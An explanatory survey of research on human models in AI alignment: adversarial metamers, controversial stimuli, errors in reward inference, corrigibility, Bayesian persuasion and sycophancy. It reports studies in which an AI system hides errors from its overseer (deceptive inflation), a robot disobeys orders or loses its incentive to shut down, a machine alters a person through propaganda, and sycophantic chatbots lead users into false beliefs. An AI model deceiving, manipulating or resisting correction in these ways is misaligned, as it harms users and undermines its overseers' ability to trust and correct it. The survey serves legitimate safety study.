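Adversarial perturbations affect a network strongly but people very little. A network can also be unaffected by changes that ruin an image for a person. Physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent are called metamers of that system.

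In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and used gradient descent to adjust it until a chosen layer of a network responded as it did to a particular photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell as the chosen layer got later, and was close to chance for the last layers. Many of these last-layer images still looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs. The researchers found this in all ten standard vision networks they tested, and speech networks gave similar results.

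An optimizer using such a network could therefore remove nearly everything that lets a person recognize an object without lowering its score. Many of these errors seem specific to individual networks, because when other networks failed to recognize one network's metamers, people tended to fail too. Averaging several networks should reduce these errors.

### Networks trained to resist adversarial images

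Developers can make a network more robust by generating adversarial images during training and teaching the network to label them as it should label the originals. This adversarial training penalizes steep slopes like those in the ripple example. The gradient should then depend more on features that also matter to people, and images optimized against robust networks affect people much more than those optimized against ordinary networks.

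Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed this with photographs from nine animal categories. They followed a network's gradient to change each photograph toward another category, limiting the total change to a distance of 30. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes to all 150,528 numbers in the photograph. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. A distance of 30, spread evenly, would change each number by about 20 of the 256 brightness levels.

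The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine categories. They chose the target category 60% of the time when a robust network had guided the changes, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes guided by a standard network had no such effect. In another condition, the robust network guided changes away from the image's original category without a specific target, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to this result.

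These figures show that the network's predictions transferred to people, but they don't quite show that people were wrong. If someone repaints a picture of a dog until it shows a crab, a viewer who calls it a crab has made no mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could count their participants' answers as errors because people with more time still gave the original label. Gaziv and colleagues didn't run a comparable check with unlimited viewing time.

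The match with people was also incomplete. Disrupting people's answers took about twice as much change as disrupting a similar robust network's, and Gaziv and colleagues say they don't know how often such networks predict effects that don't exist. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, but metamers from late layers were still harder to recognize than natural images. Requiring the optimized images to be smooth, without changing the network, helped less. Among adversarially trained networks, greater robustness did not significantly predict more recognizable metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099), so removing steep slopes can't be the whole explanation.

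### Images on which two models disagree

Good models mostly agree about ordinary images, which makes it hard to tell which of them is most like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead used optimization to find images on which two models disagree. To get an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximized

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

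where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to a 7 being in the image. The score is high only if all four terms are high. A person can't agree with both models about such an image, so her answer is evidence against at least one of them. The researchers don't need to decide the correct answer in advance.

In their first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. A generative model best predicted the participants' answers. It learns what images of each digit look like and computes which digit most probably produced a given image. Standard classifiers learn only to tell the digits apart. When the researchers designed an image to make two of these classifiers disagree, the result was often meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently detected a different digit.

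A second experiment tested 60 people on small color photographs of objects. The model that best predicted their answers was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to learn what they usually look like. Adversarially trained networks came next. No model in either experiment predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

When Golan and colleagues considered only the ordinary digits, the standard classifiers predicted people's answers better than the winning generative model did. A human model can be the most accurate on ordinary inputs and still be a poor one to optimize against. This matters for general models such as Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports that Centaur beat established cognitive models in every comparison. These comparisons measured how well Centaur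 predicted behavior, so they don't establish that inputs optimized against it would have the predicted effect on people.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) applies the same kind of test to four of the most robust classifiers available, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each of the six possible pairs, the researchers optimized images to make the two networks disagree, then asked people to classify the images. When two networks sharply disagree about an image, at least one of them must differ from people, even though it resists small perturbations.

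### Do Bayesian models transfer better?

The case for Bayesian human models is that they solve the same problem as the person from similar prior beliefs, so they should make similar mistakes. They may also have succeeded because the models of illusions and animations had few parameters and the searches could vary only a few things, such as the colors of two erasers or the moves of two characters. The eraser search, for example, could not produce television static. The ripple example suggests that restricting the search in this way could prevent many artifacts whatever model the designers used.

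Having few parameters does not seem to explain much. One model in the experiments by Golan and colleagues compared an image's pixels with those of stored examples from each category, so it had very little to learn. It came second on digits but last on color photographs. This model was also generative, so a generative model evidently needs to represent realistically what images look like. Feather and colleagues report similar metamer results for two older and simpler models, one of vision and one of hearing. Images optimized against Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks, which have millions of parameters, had large effects on people.

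Those networks also show that transfer doesn't require a narrow input space, since the search could change every pixel. A narrow space still helps, but large differences between models can remain.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest evidence of such differences in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They kept the input space the same and trained six networks with identical architectures on different tasks or data. Some learned to recognize objects or identify faces, and others learned to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. One learned to infer from a picture the settings of the 3D face generator that had produced it, which is the problem vision has to solve on the Bayesian account.

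The researchers then adjusted the generator's 398 settings by gradient descent to find faces on which the networks disagreed about similarity. Thirty people ranked pairs of these faces by how different they looked, and two other groups of 30 did the same with faces chosen in more ordinary ways. No network was significantly better than all the others at predicting how people ranked the faces chosen in ordinary ways. The network that had learned to recover the generator's settings was clearly the best at predicting rankings of the optimized faces, and a second set of optimized faces gave the same result.

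This is good evidence that it helps for a model to solve the same problem as the person. But Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the network had an advantage, because the test faces came from the same generator as its training faces. Being the best of six models also doesn't make it good enough for every purpose. Chandra and colleagues built their face model around a version of the same generator, and most of the resulting faces failed.

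Research on choices supports the same conclusion. A schedule based on CATIE steered real people better than those based on Q-learning, although both models are small and every entrant had to fill the same 100 trials. Using Bayes' rule is not enough by itself. In the kitchen animations, the search gave good results only once the viewer model also included the hypothesis that a character might be moving at random.

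Both explanations are probably partly right. Restricting the inputs limits how far a search can exploit the model's errors, and a model that solves the same problem as the person has fewer errors to exploit. None of these studies compared a Bayesian scene model with a standard network in searches over both a few scene variables and all the pixels, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

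### What each failure costs

H is the person's response, whether or not she is right. To see what the different failures cost, it helps to split H into the true value V of an input and the person's own error b:

M(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e(x)

An input with a large model error e is an artifact, while one with a large human error b exploits a real blind spot, provided that the model reproduces that error. If we again choose the best of 1,000 candidates, with independent normal terms and standard deviations of 1 for the real value V, 0.5 for b and 2 for e, the winner's average score is about 7.4. Of this, 5.7 comes from the model's error, 0.35 from the person's error and 1.4 from real value.

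If a real person examines the winner, her response will average about 1.8, which is 5.7 below the model's prediction. The designer can then easily notice the gap and discard the output or repair the model, so artifacts do little harm under these conditions.

If the model has replaced the person, the 7.4 is the only score on record. The system could keep producing explanations or designs that any user would immediately reject, while its developers see the score improve.

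An output that exploits a real blind spot passes in both cases. The person can't notice the 0.35 that comes from her own error, because the same error affects her judgment of the output. Her review can even make such outputs a larger share of those that remain. Suppose 60 of 100 high-scoring outputs are good, 30 are artifacts and 10 exploit real blind spots. If she rejects all the artifacts, the share that exploits blind spots rises from 10% to 14%, and those outputs now have a real person's approval.

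It also matters how carefully the overseer, the person whose verdicts are meant to guide the system, looks at each output. Elsayed and colleagues' images misled people who saw them for about 70 milliseconds, but people with unlimited time could usually recognize the objects. An overseer with a few seconds for each output may approve some that she would reject on a closer look. Whether an output is a blind spot or an artifact can therefore depend on how much time she has.

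Nothing steers the search toward the person's blind spots that the model misses, but it may still find one by chance. The model's prediction will then differ from the person's verdict, and a designer who treats that verdict as correct will record the difference as a model error.

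## How errors in the human model corrupt inferred values

In the experiments described so far, a designer chose what people should see, believe or do, and errors in the human model only made the search less effective. In a learn-from design such as the assistance game, such an error can lead the machine to infer the wrong goal, which it may pursue competently without misleading anyone.

### Different people who behave identically

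A person's behavior depends on what she wants and how she turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the process of turning wants into actions as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. The policy lists the action she takes in every situation. A machine that has learned her policy still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

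Suppose someone always takes the stairs. She may be rational and like stairs. She may hate stairs and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Or she may want nothing at all and climb them from fixed habit. The same construction works for any policy π. Let R_π give 1 to the actions π takes and 0 to all others. A planner that maximizes R_π produces π, and so does a planner that minimizes −R_π. A planner that returns π for every reward produces it even if the reward is zero everywhere.

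Watching the overseer for longer does not resolve this ambiguity, because the proof already assumes that the machine knows what she would do in every situation. Some other ambiguities about rewards do shrink as a machine sees a person act in more environments.

Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program that describes any fitting pair can compute π by applying p to R, and a few more lines turn π into any of those three pairs. Their shortest programs are therefore almost as short as the shortest for any pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so a sensible account of someone is about as long as an account with both reversed.

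These results require a programming language in which such basic operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the absurd ones. The realistic account would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

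Evidence about how someone reasons could help where behavior alone cannot. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be relying on her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and may believe he has the better hand because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. Her reasoning would reveal which is correct, but only to someone who knew what the signals in her brain represented.

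### Whether modest assumptions are enough

The main reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, which they largely accept, is that nobody seriously thinks people always choose what they like least. People often reach similar judgments about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

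In the softmax-rational model, choice probabilities depend only on β × value, so changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every prediction the same. The small assumption that β is positive rules out the reversed reading. The model also rules out the reading with no reward, because it predicts that someone with no preferences chooses at random.

To account for systematic mistakes, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried a weaker assumption, that people act almost optimally given their own beliefs about how the world works, even if those beliefs are wrong. Their algorithm estimates these beliefs from people's actions. With only one task to learn from, it could explain any behavior by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the target. Using several tasks makes this harder, as does assuming that the person's beliefs somewhat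 resemble real physics.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a pad. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the machine could use those estimates to help people play. But the method needs training tasks in which the person's reward is already known. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the right beliefs was usually too difficult without them. Experimenters can supply a known goal in a game by telling people where to land, but it is much less clear how they would do so for an assistant meant to learn what someone wants from her career.

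### How much a small error matters

Even a good human model will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that, in the worst case, there is almost no limit to how much a slight error can distort the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her reward parameter θ determines which end she prefers, with values near 0 favoring low numbers. The machine assumes her choices are softmax-rational. They are, except that when θ is close to 0 she is about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a number in one tiny interval next to 1. If the machine sees only a choice from that interval, it infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observations, and any assumed model with continuous actions,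 it is possible to construct a person like this whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount.

This result depends on unlucky data. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she picks a number in it about once in 1,700 choices. A machine given a representative sample of her choices, most of which would favor the low end, would recover. Hong and colleagues think the construction is unlikely to arise in practice.

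Their positive result limits the average error:

E[‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the person's actual choice probabilities with the model's, averaged over the situations she gets into. The bound needs two assumptions:

- Her behavior has to pick out a single θ once the machine has the true human model. This sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.
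- The log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, has to curve downward at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises cannot become attractive again later.

The second assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

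With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true θ predicts her choices worse than a perfect model would, by exactly D. The machine picks the θ that fits best. No θ can fit better than a perfect model, so moving from the true θ to the best-fitting one improves the fit by at most D. Because of the curvature, if the two values are a distance d apart, this move improves the fit by at least (c/2)d². Therefore (c/2)d² ≤ D, which gives the bound.

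The bound on the squared error in θ is proportional to D, so halving the limit on the typical error requires cutting D to a quarter. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the typical error can be as large as 0.2. The bound can also be too loose to use. For people with wrong beliefs about what their actions do, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. Their grid worlds had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, which makes the multiplier 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs would allow D to reach 750, even though θ could only lie between 1 and 4 in the experiment.

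The experiments are therefore better evidence about the size of the error. In the grid worlds, the simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer the location of the landing pad from simulated people who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to fly. In every case, when D was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

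Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that assumed skilled flying could easily infer that the crash site was the target. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then moved the machine's human model step by step from a near-perfect pilot toward the imitator. The inferred location became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the machine had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved its human model by mixing in a model of how the players actually flew. Researchers who don't have such a model may fix one bias while leaving another that had partly canceled it.

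Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude, more pessimistically, that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The constant c may account for much of the disagreement. If a change in what someone wants barely affects her behavior, c is close to zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues allows a very large error.

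### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in the human model leave the machine's choices unchanged. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for necessary and sufficient conditions on the errors that each standard behavioral model can tolerate.

A wrong β is often harmless. Suppose a person has β = 2 and picks A over B 88% of the time, so A is better by 1 point. A machine that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2 points. It also doubles every other gap, so it still ranks her options correctly and makes the same choices for her as it would with the right β. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* for robots that use the best-fitting reward. It does not hold for robots that average over possible rewards using a prior, because the prior makes some reward sizes more likely than others. The doubled scale would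 also matter if the machine had to weigh her preferences against a penalty of known size.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose an impatient person counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value, so she takes 1 point today over an option worth 1.5 points tomorrow. A machine that assumes she is rational and counts tomorrow's rewards at 98% of their value will infer that the later option is worth at most 1.02 points. If it later has to choose between that option and another worth 1.1 points, it will wrongly pick the second.

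### Wrong assumptions about the available options

What a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. If a robot assumes she considered both packs, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

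The inference uses the softmax formula, with a sum over the set C of options that she supposedly had:

P(θ | choice, C) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r_θ(choice)) / Σ_{c in C} exp(β r_θ(c))

Let β = 1, and suppose a shopper is one of two types. The thrifty type values the cheap pack at 2 and the flashy pack at 0, and the other type has the opposite values. If the shopper sees only the flashy pack, she buys it with probability 1 whichever type she is, so the purchase is no evidence of her values. But if the robot thinks she saw both packs, it calculates that a thrifty shopper would buy the flashy one with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and the other type would do so with probability 88%. Suppose she is thrifty, and the robot was 80% sure of this before the purchase. It is now 65% sure that she is not. If she overlooks the cheap pack again next week, its confidence in this wrong conclusion rises to 93%.

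Freedman and colleagues used navigation problems with patches of lava to simulate several kinds of mistake that a machine can make about a person's options. The median loss was zero for each kind, because the machine usually ended up with an equally good plan. The average loss was highest (2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst) when the machine's model left out some of the person's real options and the best option in the model wasn't actually available. Suppose that both routes open to someone cross a lot of lava, and she takes the slightly better one. If the model omits the other route and includes several safer ones that she didn't have, her choice looks like the worst available, so the machine infers that she likes lava.

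If the person would have made the same choice from the set the machine assumes as from the real one, mistakes about the options cancel out on average, provided the machine is as likely to assume too many options as too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large set, which makes the worst case less likely. That would not have helped the shopper, whose robot went wrong by assuming too many options. Their advice rests mostly on randomly generated sets, and they acknowledge that real people overlook options less randomly.

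### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback largely avoids this problem, because developers know which two outputs they asked a person to compare. But the person may not know everything the AI system did to produce those outputs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens if the training method wrongly assumes that the person does.

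In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. The values here are made up to show how the incentive works. To the user, a successful installation is worth 3, a failed one is worth −2, and a failed one with a hidden error is worth −3, because she will waste time before she discovers the error. When the log shows no errors and no details, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded and a 20% chance that the assistant hid an error, so she values this outcome at 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. The assistant can also print a long log that proves success, but the time spent reading it lowers the value to her by 0.5.

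| What happened | True value | Value she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Success, short log | 3 | 1.8 |
| Success, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Failure, error shown | −2 | −2 |
| Failure, error hidden | −3 | 1.8 |

If she is softmax-rational with β = 1, she prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 98% of the time. A training method that assumes she sees everything treats her comparisons as evidence about true value, but it learns the values in the right-hand column instead. The assistant that scores best on that column hides its errors when it fails and prints long logs when it succeeds.

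Lang and colleagues define both behaviors by comparison with the truly best policy. *Deceptive inflation* makes performance look better by increasing the person's average overestimate of it. Hiding the error does this, raising her overestimate from 0 to 4.8. *Overjustification* makes the person worse off in order to reduce her underestimate of performance. The long log lowers her underestimate from 1.2 to 0 but leaves her worse off by 0.5.

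They prove that if what the person sees depends only on what happened, and training finds the policy that looks best to her, then that policy is either truly optimal or shows at least one of these behaviors. The average value she believes a policy has equals its true value, plus her average overestimate, minus her average underestimate. So a policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is worse must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best one does.

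Even a reward model that predicted the overseer's verdicts perfectly would reward the hidden failure, because the error lies in treating her verdicts as reports on something she did not see. If she knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average and the incentive to hide failures would disappear, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They tested their theory only on small simulated problems. Lang and Forré point to more direct evidence from Wen and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language models can mislead evaluators with limited time or skill into overrating the models' answers and programs.

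### What a model of the overseer's beliefs recovers

A learn-from method interprets a person's approval using a model of what she believes. Lang and colleagues represent those beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré consider this an unrealistic description of people's beliefs and impractical to write down, so they use a shorter list of believed feature strengths, f_believed.

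In one example, an evaluator rates programs on security vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She believes that four programs have the values (0,1,0,1), (0,0,1,1), (0,3,0,2) and (0,0,0,1) for these features, in that order. She is right about the first three, but she missed a vulnerability in the last, whose true values are (1,0,0,1). Suppose her actual weights are −10 for a vulnerability and 2 for validity. She gives the last program a score of 2 because she believes it has no vulnerability.

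A method that assumes the overseer saw everything can infer from the other programs that validity is worth 2, and from that it wrongly infers that the vulnerability is worth exactly 0. A method that models her beliefs accounts for the fact that she never thought she was rating a vulnerability, so her scores are compatible with any weight for it, including a positive weight that would reward vulnerabilities.

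More feedback can fill that gap. Suppose she also rates a program in which she does notice a vulnerability, with believed features (1,0,0,1), and gives it −8. Subtracting her score of 2 for (0,0,0,1) gives the correct weight of −10, even though she still misjudges the other program. Her feedback cannot distinguish between two sets of weights that give the same score to every example as she understood it. This ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the examples cover enough combinations of features to express whatever the AI system can do. If no evaluator ever notices a flaw, its weight remains undetermined unless the designers have some other information about how much it matters.

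The method also has to get the overseer's beliefs right. Lang and Forré prove that designers don't need an exact model of them. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity about her values. But a flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Designers face a milder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the fewer assumptions they make about a person, the less they can learn from her feedback. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré leave the empirical work to others.

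### How a wrong model weakens deference to correction

A machine that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to follow her orders, because they are evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's preferences from her orders so far, and then does what seems best for her. If its model of her is right and it uses her orders optimally, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does better if she sometimes makes mistakes, and all of that advantage comes from the times it disobeys.

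With a wrong model, the same reasoning can lead the robot to ignore a good order. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, labeled here as retreat, stay put and advance, whose values on two features are (−1,−1), (0,0) and (1,1). If the person's weights on the features are θ₁ and θ₂, the actions are worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. Staying put is never the single best action, whatever the weights are, so the robot treats an order to stay put as a mistake and does something else.

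Now suppose she gave the order because moving in either direction is dangerous, but the robot's model leaves out danger. If her first two weights are 1 and her weight on danger is −5, the three actions are really worth −7, 0 and −3. A robot that has correctly learned the first two weights will advance and lose 3 points. If its model included danger, it could recognize that the order made sense.

Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models are missing features obey less than they should, and robots whose models include extra, irrelevant features obey more. They therefore recommend a model that is too complex over one that is too simple. They also found that a robot acting on the best-fitting reward should almost always obey the first order it receives, so if it is about to disobey that order, its model is probably missing features.

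*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove a machine's incentive to shut down when told to. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. If shutting down isn't worthwhile under any reward function to which the machine assigns some probability, the command can't give it an incentive to obey. Carey argues that obedience to shutdown commands should rest on much weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified piece of software.

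Even a flawless correction may leave the machine favoring the wrong goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can infer when every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a wrong one. Suppose the person's correction is the only best action under her true goal and one of two best actions under the wrong goal. A machine that assumes she is perfectly rational gives the correction a probability of 1 under the true goal and 1/2 under the wrong one. If it was 10% sure of the true goal before the correction, it is only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18%, sure afterward.

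Uncertainty about a person's rationality can also give a machine a reason to change her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can alter someone, for example through propaganda, so that she pursues a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose her original goal reaches 10% of its maximum value if the machine leaves her alone and 9% if it alters her, while the easy goal reaches 100%. The machine assigns a 95% probability that her original goal still counts after the change, and a 5% probability that her new behavior shows what she wants in her new circumstances. Altering her then has an expected value of 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 9%, or about 13.6%, compared with 10% for leaving her alone. Keeping θ fixed does not prevent this, because one of the machine's candidate rewards already covers what she would want after being altered.

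## Why an accurate human model is also a hazard

A better human model would fix many of these problems. A machine using it would infer fewer wrong goals, and a search against it would produce fewer artifacts. But a search for whatever wins a person's approval would also become better at finding her real blind spots.

### What is left when the model makes no errors

The earlier example split each score into real value, human error and model error. Model error accounted for 5.7 of the 7.4 points scored by the best of 1,000 candidates. Suppose the designers perfect the model, so that model error is always zero. The winning score falls to about 3.6, with 2.9 points from real value and 0.7 from human error, both twice what they were. The person's verdict now matches the model's prediction, so she finds nothing wrong when she reviews the winner, even though she overrates it by 0.7 points.

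On these numbers the better model is worth having because it adds 1.5 points of real value, but one serious weakness in her judgment can change that. Suppose she would overrate one of the 1,000 candidates by 20 points. If the model misses this blind spot, the search is no more likely to pick that candidate than any other, and the winner is still worth about 2.9. If the model reproduces it, the search picks that candidate practically every time, and its real value averages 0. The more accurate model therefore gives a worse result. Similarly, a more humanlike model would have found the face illusions that the search for them missed.

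An overseer who reasoned better would have fewer blind spots, but she could still be steered. The San Francisco observer reasoned perfectly and could still be misled, though she didn't know anyone had touched her thermometer. Economists have worked out what happens when the person does know.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit each defendant, and she knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

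If he finds out nothing, she acquits everyone. If he finds out everything, she convicts the guilty 30%. He does better with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and an investigation flags all of them along with a fraction q of the innocent. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q). This has to be at least 1/2 for the judge to convict, so 0.7q can be at most 0.3, and the largest q that works is 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60.

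She wouldn't get more verdicts right by ignoring him. With his investigation, she gets 70 of the 100 right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), and she would also get 70 right if she acquitted everyone. The investigation doesn't increase the number of correct verdicts, but it leads her to send 30 innocent people to prison.

Bayes' rule does limit the prosecutor, because the judge's average belief after the investigation has to equal her belief before it. She ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. But her verdict depends on whether her belief reaches a threshold, and the rule doesn't fix how often that happens. The prosecutor loses nothing by letting her become certain that 40 defendants are innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway, and doing so lets him raise her belief in the other 60 cases exactly to the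 threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain in this way whenever the other person wouldn't already do what he wants and a slight change in her belief wouldn't change her action.

How much the prosecutor gains depends on the judge's threshold. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, he can get at most 0.3/t of the defendants convicted. That is 60% for t = 0.5 but 33% for t = 0.9. At t = 0.99, he can get fewer than one innocent person convicted per 100 defendants, in addition to the 30 who are guilty. An ideal reasoner leaves a persuader much less room if she requires near certainty than if she approves anything more likely good than bad. But requiring near certainty also makes her reject many good things when the evidence for them is weak.

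The prosecutor also has to know what probability of guilt the judge requires to convict. Suppose she requires 60%, but he believes she requires 50%. He flags 30 innocent people as before, so each flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and she acquits all of them. Had he known her threshold, he would have flagged only 20 innocent people and won 50 convictions.

The 2025 paper *Data-Driven Persuasion* considers a prosecutor who is ignorant in another way. The judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of all defendants. If the judge convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, the guilty share could be anything from 20% (half of those convicted and none of those acquitted) to 70% (all of those convicted and half of those acquitted). Ignorance about the judge makes the prosecutor's plan less reliable, and an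 accurate model of her would remove that obstacle.

### A chatbot that agrees with an ideal reasoner

People who talk to a chatbot usually know much less about what shapes its replies than this judge knew about the prosecutor. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In delusional spiraling, someone becomes confident of an outlandish belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time of the paper. A common explanation is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users and validate what they say.

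The simulated user wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation it is true, and she starts out 50% sure. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The bot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth.
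3. The bot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim most raises her belief in what she just said, whether or not it is true.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 3/2 or 2/3. To become 99% sure of it, she needs odds of 99 to 1, so she has to hear twelve more replies against the truth than for it (1.5¹² is about 130). With an impartial bot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

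Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. For each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. The rate was significantly above the baseline even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. Replies that are all sycophantic contain no information about vaccines. The user becomes confident of one view or the other depending on what she happened to say early on, because each statement brings a reply that makes her more likely to repeat it. A bot that made random claims without regard to her opinion did less damage at every level.

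The bot picks, one reply at a time, what best supports the human's latest statement, without planning to convince her of anything. It can do this because its model of her is exact, so none of the false beliefs it produces comes from an error in the model.

### True statements and forewarned users

Preventing the bot from making things up reduced the problem but did not end it. A truthful sycophant reports whichever of its two pieces of evidence better supports the user's opinion. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of favoring vaccine safety, so the chance that at least one points the other way is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. The bot can therefore truthfully support a user who says vaccines are dangerous that often, whereas an impartial bot would do so 40% of the time.

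When she says they are safe, the bot reports evidence of danger only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. If the bot is always sycophantic, its true statements therefore push her further from the truth, on average, once she is about 71% sure of the falsehood. She can reach that point by hearing three more pieces of evidence for danger than for safety. Under these rules, a conversation with no time limit would end with her 99% confident in the falsehood about 15% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the impartial bot.

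Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the bot might be sycophantic. She first treated every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then inferred the level from the bot's replies while she learned about vaccines. The warning greatly reduced the rate of confident false belief at every level, but the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she usually noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the bot.

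With the two measures combined, the rate rose with sycophancy and was significantly above the baseline from 20% upward. The truthful bot was more effective against a forewarned user than the bot that made things up. The researchers suspect that selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to detect.

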